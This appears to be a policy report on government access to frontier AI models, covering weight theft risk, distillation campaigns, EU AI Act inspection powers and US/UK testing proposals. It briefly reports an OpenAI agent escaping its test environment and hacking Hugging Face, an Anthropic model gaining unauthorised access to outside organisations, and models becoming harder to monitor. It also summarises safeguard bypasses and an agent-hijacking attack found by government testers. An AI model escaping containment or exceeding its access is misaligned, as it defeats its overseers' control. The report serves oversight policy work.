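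JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by no longer sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that Bank of America did the same. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that security specialists were checking the separate systems through which banks send it files. It offered to help individual banks find a secure way to provide what its examiners needed.

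The break-in shows that a well-established regulator can miss an intruder for a long time. It does not prove that a government cannot guard weights, since no sensible agency would keep them in an email account. A theft from an AI regulator could also make every developer less willing to cooperate, including those that lost nothing.

### What leaks through ordinary queries

Securing a model's weights does not protect all of its value, because rivals can distil the model through the interface that customers use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved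 nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had raised its count to more than 151 million for May to July, or about 1.6 million a day, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also describes campaigns by other Chinese developers. The company warned that its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. In its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

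The US government supports the accusations. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) name six companies that they say extracted billions of tokens from American models. Some of the details cannot be right. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

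In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Tian's quoted remarks do not cover that objection.

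The number of prompts in a regulator's tests would add little to this problem. An examiner who sent 100,000 prompts would collect less than 0.1% of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months. But examiners may receive raw chains of thought, which rivals very much want and developers try to hide from customers. One Chinese developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. A regulator should therefore protect its test transcripts almost as carefully as any other technical secret, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

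### Illustration: a copy for every government

If one government can demand a copy of the weights, others may demand one too. Suppose n sites each hold a copy, each site has the same chance p of a breach in a year, and breaches at different sites are independent. The chance that no site is breached that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows the true value of p, so the 2% in this table is an assumption.

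| Sites with a copy | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

Real sites are not equally secure, and their risks are not independent. If they all use the same faulty software, an attacker may break into several at once, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one breach. Attackers also look for the weakest site, and one badly guarded copy can add more risk than several well-guarded ones. If a developer has a 1% chance of a breach and a regulator with a second copy has a 5% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%.

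### Illustration: a narrow way out

If a site's equipment limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 1,000 days to transfer out, compared with a little over two hours at the one gigabit per second assumed earlier.

That limit would leave plenty of room for test results, since a gigabyte holds 250 million tokens of text at about four bytes per token. But the large model described earlier produces two megabytes of activations per token, so a gigabyte would hold the activations for only 500 tokens. Examiners would therefore have to analyse activations on site and take away the conclusions.

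The limit gives defenders more time, but they still have to notice the theft. At one gigabyte a day, intruders who went undetected for as long as those at the OCC could have taken about 640 gigabytes, well over half of the file. If they had first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, they could have taken the full set in 250 days.

A daily limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. It suits an inspection site better than the servers that run a popular product, which may have to send customers far more than a gigabyte of text a day. Some valuable secrets take up hardly any space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion to the 2024 study, points out that someone can pass on an important training technique in a brief conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen.

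### Examiners compared with the developer's own staff

Supporters of inspection reply that a few examiners add little to the risk a developer already takes with its employees. American prosecutors, for example, charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centres. If 200 employees have access to the weights and eight examiners join them, the insider risk rises by only 4%, assuming each examiner is as likely as an employee to steal the weights or let an intruder in.

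This reply is convincing when the weights stay in the developer's custody, the examiners follow rules at least as strict as those for employees, and their access ends with the inspection. An inspection room or a well-designed enclave can meet these conditions. It does not justify giving the regulator its own copy, because that adds eight people and also a new site with its own administrators, suppliers and software flaws.

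The comparison with employees is also weaker if examiners connect from the regulator's network, since an intruder there could use their accounts to reach the model. The same examiners may also visit every leading developer, which would make them unusually attractive targets for bribery or blackmail. And examiners add proportionally more risk as developers improve their own security. If a company cut the number of employees who can reach the weights from 200 to ten, the same eight examiners would raise the insider risk by 80%. The regulator would then need to let its examiners run tests without direct access to the weights.

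An inspection could reduce the risk of theft at a careless developer. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops as well as in data centres. An examiner who found copies on laptops could have the developer delete them.

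## The European Union's power to demand access

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to open almost any part of a general-purpose AI model to its examiners, including the weights. It has had this power since August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent developers formal questions and obtained some access by agreement, but had not announced any order for access.

### From documents to an evaluation

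The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers must generally keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group.

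The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can do this to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but only when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. In that case it does not have to ask for documents first.

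The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of that panel, to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must give the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before sending it, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, and the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission can fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions, as well as for refusing access to a model.

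A developer might still choose to pay a fine rather than expose its most valuable secrets. Article 93 gives the Commission a stronger threat by letting it restrict a model in the EU or make the developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern.

It is less clear whether the Commission can demand a model before its release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. A developer that wanted to keep examiners away from an unreleased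 model would probably argue first that the definition excludes it. No EU court has ruled on the question.

### What an access order can cover

Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code but not weights. The Commission filled in the details on July 20, 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on August 10. Article 2 of the regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request:

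- interfaces through which examiners query the model
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The last item should cover reading activations and steering the model. The list does not include fine-tuning, but it is not exhaustive. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the words "but is not limited to" allow it to ask for more.

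Each order must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot grant access but slow the tests down. An examiner who needed to send a million prompts in 20 days would have to average about 35 a minute, so a limit of ten a minute would leave more than two-thirds of them unsent.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". An evaluation of a chatbot's filters would hardly justify asking for the model's weights, but an evaluation of what the model could do without those filters might.

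The regulation does not specify where the weights must stay. "Access to model weights" could mean studying them on the developer's own machines or receiving a copy, the fourth and fifth of the five degrees of access. Article 78 of the Act allows authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, which favours the developer's machines, but the Commission could easily have ruled out a copy and did not. The regulation also sets no security standard for wherever the Commission might store one.

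The Commission published a draft for comment in March. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, quoted the draft at length, but the final text differs from it in several places.

| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs | The Commission may have them disabled and removed | The Commission may have them disabled |
| Employee-level access | One item in the list | One item, with an express statement that access can go further |
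| An expert's past contracts | With the developer under evaluation, over 12 months | With any developer, over at least 12 months |
| Choosing experts | An open selection procedure | A call for interest, with the option of a standing list |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the phrase about employees because their access varies from one company to another. "Employee" access to weights could mean access for only ten engineers at one developer and for 200 at another. The association wanted the Commission to ask only for what was "necessary and proportionate". The final text kept the phrase about employees and used the looser word "appropriate".

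The association also complained that a developer could not contest the terms before it had to comply. The final regulation still provides no quick appeal. A developer can ask for more time, and it can ask the EU's General Court to annul the order, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. In an urgent case, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

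### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that might record the Commission's access, as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

The rule's main purpose is to stop developers from preparing for the tests. Even from a list of the activations the examiners looked at, a developer would learn what they suspect. Good secret tests take months to write, and the AI Office would want to use the same ones on several developers' models. It could not safely do so if the first developer kept a copy.

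But companies also use logs to detect stolen accounts. If an intruder obtained an examiner's password and used it at night to extract activations in bulk, the developer's logs would normally show the hour, the address and the amount of data. Without those logs, the theft might go unnoticed, and if the model later turned up elsewhere, investigators could not tell whether it had leaked through the evaluation. Nor could the Commission easily prove that its own examiners were innocent. Microsoft discovered the break-in at the American bank regulator through unusual account activity, which is the kind of evidence this rule could remove.

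The words "to the extent necessary" allow the compromise described earlier, a log of the type and size of each operation but not its content. The developer could also keep its login records. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a full log of its own, but the Commission should do so. It could give the developer a hash of that log every day, so that an investigator could later check whether anyone had altered the log.

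The change from "disable and remove" to "disable" helps because "remove" could have meant uninstalling security software or deleting old records. A developer can turn a disabled log back on when the examiners leave.

A developer that cannot see the Commission's questions can still tell which account is sending them, so it could give that account a more cautious version of the model. The regulation forbids restrictions that materially impede an evaluation, but the Commission would need something like the hash checks described earlier to detect a substitution.

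### Outside experts and business secrets

Article 3 of the regulation lists factors for the Commission to consider when it judges whether an expert is independent, including shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier work for the Commission; and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. This discretion matters because few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked with developers. In late 2026, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce all had arrangements to work inside OpenAI, and a strict ban on experts with recent contracts would have excluded all four.

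Experts must sign a declaration of interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must check their security before appointing them. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person does not qualify.

Article 3 requires an expert to be independent only until the appointment ends. An expert could finish examining one company and then join its rival without any waiting period, though still under a duty of secrecy. By contrast, the regulation requires the lawyers and technical experts who represent a developer in a case to tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it. When they do, they must also confirm that they no longer have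 the confidential documents.

Article 8, which covers access to the Commission's file, sets out the role of those representatives. A developer that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, but some of it may belong to a competitor, for example if the Commission compared the developer's safeguards with those of its rivals. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. A few named outside advisers may normally read the whole file, except the Commission's internal papers, but may use it only for that case or related ones. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if disclosing it would do more harm than withholding it would do to the defence.

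Article 9 generally forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets from such proceedings. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a version that can be shown to others. If the company misses that deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also release a genuine secret when there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before releasing it.

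Companies that supply documents voluntarily are taken to agree that the other side's advisers may see them. A developer that shares a sensitive report informally, hoping to avoid a formal request, should therefore mark the secrets in it as carefully as it would when answering one.

### What the Code of Practice means by outside evaluation

Evaluators chosen by developers would do most outside testing in Europe under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants helped write the Code. According to PPC Land, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta declined. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements but can do so another way.

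Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they should give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards where one exists.

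The Code gives examples of useful access but does not set a minimum for each kind of test, partly because different tests need different access and any fixed list would soon be out of date. Developers might also treat a list as the most they had to offer. Without a minimum, however, a signatory can give an evaluator a few days with an ordinary interface and call that appropriate. Outside researchers tried to fill this gap with the levels AL1 to AL3, which are not binding.

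The AI Office has done more to define who is suitable to evaluate models than what access they should have. It presented a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and published the results in October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

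In November, the Office was still seeking input on access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop's questions include which internal models, logs and incident records these evaluators should see, who should settle disputes over the scope of their work, and when a developer may redact their findings. The redaction problem had come up weeks earlier in METR's work at Anthropic.

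In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access will not be enough even if the Office defines it well. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help an examiner judge a developer's safety case, though an examiner with good access could also ask the developer's staff about the choices directly.

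### GPT-5.5 Cyber and Mythos in Brussels

In spring 2026, the Commission could not yet compel developers to give it access to their models, so it had to rely on voluntary offers. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer. Officials had not yet decided whether access would go to the AI Office, its parent department, or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

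Talks with Anthropic went more slowly. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" about Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had started the debate. Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access, and he did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no power to demand access.

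It is unclear what the Commission had asked for, so the episode may be unfair to Anthropic when told, as it often is, as a contrast between a helpful company and a reluctant one. When another journalist asked how the Commission would keep a model secure once it had access, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions, and a developer whose model was good at hacking had reason to want a fuller answer.

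In June, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos and cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to a preview, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. An EU access order would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic would then have faced conflicting orders from the EU and the United States.

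Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, three months after selected partners had received it. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and said that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. So five weeks after the Commission gained the power to compel access, both companies had given an EU agency access by agreement. The power may have helped the negotiations, but ENISA works on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act.

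### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, headed "Simple request for information", on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The answers about access could give the Office its first systematic picture of how much developers consider appropriate. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen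 said that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon received formal questions as well. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Before the Office can evaluate a model to check compliance, it must show that information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, and gaps in voluntary disclosures may not meet that requirement.

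Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The exclusion for models still in development may apply to them. An OpenAI agent running on a model already on sale would be easier to bring under the Act than one running on a prototype.

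In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A developer can describe that problem in writing, but the Office could measure it only with access to the model and its chains of thought.

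The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Hungary went further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers.

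Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission can demand access to a model without first opening an investigation. If it finds the replies insufficient, it can consult the national representatives and send its first order under Article 92.

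## Access in the United States and the United Kingdom

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had given its AI testing body a legal right to examine a frontier model. Both bodies tested what developers chose to share. But the American government had other ways to pressure developers, and members of Congress had proposed several kinds of compulsory inspection.

### Testing by agreement

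The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. The American centre, then under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. By mid-2026 it was also working voluntarily with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

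In November 2024, the two bodies published their first joint test of a model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skills in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get past its safeguards. In most cases, the American team got past the built-in safeguards it tested.

Developers have since shared more than the finished product. OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had received helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, and the chains of thought of the model that monitors conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic gave the testers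 several configurations of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. Comparing them helps show which layer of protection stops an attack.

This access is suitable for testing safeguards. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that this was getting harder. Experts needed more than seven hours to get around one model's safeguards, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

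In terms of the five degrees of access, this amounts to queries plus some documents and conversations with staff. Both governments can get deeper access when a developer publishes its model's weights. In 2025 CAISI downloaded the weights of several models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers, without needing anyone's permission.

### When a developer refuses

UK AISI can do very little if a developer refuses access. When Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in September 2026, the institute could not penalize the company or appeal to an official. Anthropic voluntarily gave it a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

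The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. eWeek reported that, in autumn 2026, the government was still considering a statutory testing duty.

Britain already has a stronger inspection power, but it is meant for online safety. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an online service to show remotely, in real time, how its algorithms work. It can also enter premises and carry out an audit. The Act covers services where people search or share content, including some chatbots, and deals with illegal material and harm to children. Ofcom could hardly use these powers to find out whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon. But the Act shows that Parliament will accept inspection of a technology company's systems to address a specific harm.

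CAISI cannot compel access either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training plans, safety tests, and how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The preview and the export order

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a preview period of up to 30 days for the government to access new models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the arrangement a few days later as voluntary. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that allowed the full period would just meet the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest level of access. A developer could also take part by allowing only two weeks, which would fall short of that minimum.

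Also in June, the government issued an export-control order that covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and some versions of Mythos. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so a developer can comply by blocking users without giving the government any new information about what the model can do.

The order may still have made access easier to get. A developer considering whether to refuse a voluntary preview now has to take into account what happened to Fable 5. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers face something close to a licensing system, but without a statute that defines what officials may examine, how long they may take, or how a developer can challenge a decision. Such pressure can get officials an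 early look at a model, but it is less suited to regular inspection because each new administration or dispute can change the terms.

### Secret rules and hired auditors

The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the rules in a preview that largely left out developers of open-source models.

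The test questions have to stay secret, but the rules for who gets tested, how much access testers get, and what happens after a bad result can still be public. Bank supervisors keep their findings about each bank confidential but publish the rules they apply. Without published rules, a small developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its larger rivals, and the public cannot tell whether a model that "passed" was queried for three days or seriously tested for a month. Developers of open models have a particular reason to want the details early, since they cannot withdraw weights after releasing them.

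The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that AI's high-stakes outputs should not be accepted on "institutional faith" alone. When a framework is secret, outsiders have to trust both the developer and the government that tested its model.

CAISI's place in the Commerce Department also raises doubts about its independence. Its present mission, which the department set in June 2025, is both to test models and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The two jobs can conflict, for example if CAISI found a serious fault in a model that American companies were selling abroad. The testers could still do honest work, but their results would go to officials with commercial reasons to play down the fault.

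On September 29, 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters named them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

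The auditors' independence will depend heavily on their contracts. A company that hires an auditor can usually replace it, and Boeing's delegates showed the risk of examiners depending on the firm they examine. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and called for mandatory, independent audits. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot with outside evaluators after the pilot had begun, which gives some support to their warning about voluntary commitments.

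GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* offers a more detailed plan for evaluators to work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It recommends that they study how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Companies must hire an auditor by the December deadline, but they could do so without accepting any of these terms.

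### Three state laws built on reporting

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the laws provides for state officials to test models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in requiring reports on unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

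New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

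Under California's definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the developer would have no duty under that definition to tell the state until someone was killed or injured. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm. Requiring prompt notice of every theft would be an easy improvement, because the regulator would not need to see any weights.

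State attorneys general can subpoena documents if they suspect a violation, but under these laws the grounds for suspicion will often have to come from the developer's own reports, a whistleblower or a visible accident. From 2028, the Illinois audits could also provide grounds.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, in contrast to 2023, when OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models. The state laws fit that description well, but in Congress the idea of licensing had returned by the end of 2026.

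### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model, and how | How the government could act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | The Energy Department, using the developer's data, weights and design details | Keep a model off the market until the developer complies |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Outside auditors with full access to records, staff and systems | Fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day |
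| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (outline November 2026, discussion draft by early December) | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or public use | Block release, or issue an emergency halt |
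| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) | Federal examiners inside the company, with full access to facilities and models | Seek penalties from companies that hide serious risks |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs for release |

#### Government examiners

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made the boldest demand for information in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, whose stated aim is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, explains in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that developers would have to disclose essentially everything about a system before deploying it. The Energy Department would study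 the material and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight.

MIRI supports the bill but objects that it would not cover models during training or internal use. This gap is serious because in some of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026, models had escaped from test environments. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months without triggering the duty to disclose.

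The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November, and a discussion draft was out by early December. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three main bills before Congress in December.

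SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, evaluators would need benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, much like the material METR saw at Anthropic.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would start in July 2028, after the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

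*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, also calls for federal examiners inside the leading developers. National laboratories, health agencies, and defence and intelligence bodies would work with the government's standards institute to publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on those for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Examiners would check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from theft and misuse. They would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

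The framework compares these examiners to Pentagon staff in weapons factories, who are there partly because the government is buying the weapons. Most frontier models go to private customers, so nuclear power plants, which the framework also mentions, are a closer match. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating plant, and its rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the site's security and safety requirements. An AI statute could use similar wording, but it would have to specify which employees' access the inspectors' access should match.

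#### Licensed verifiers and company evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would leave the examination to private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act draft in June and the FRONTIER Act in July. The July bill went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November, Trahan published a summary of a new version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December.

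The July *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since replaced, shows how licensed verification could work. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Commerce Department describing its methods, staff and subcontractors, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it would assess "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety framework.

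The July bill also gave verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Boeing's delegates had no comparable incentive to tell the aviation regulator about the ten-second test.

Its safety standard was much looser. A developer's protections would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers with the same access to a model could disagree about whether it met this standard, and more access to the weights would not settle the disagreement. They would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

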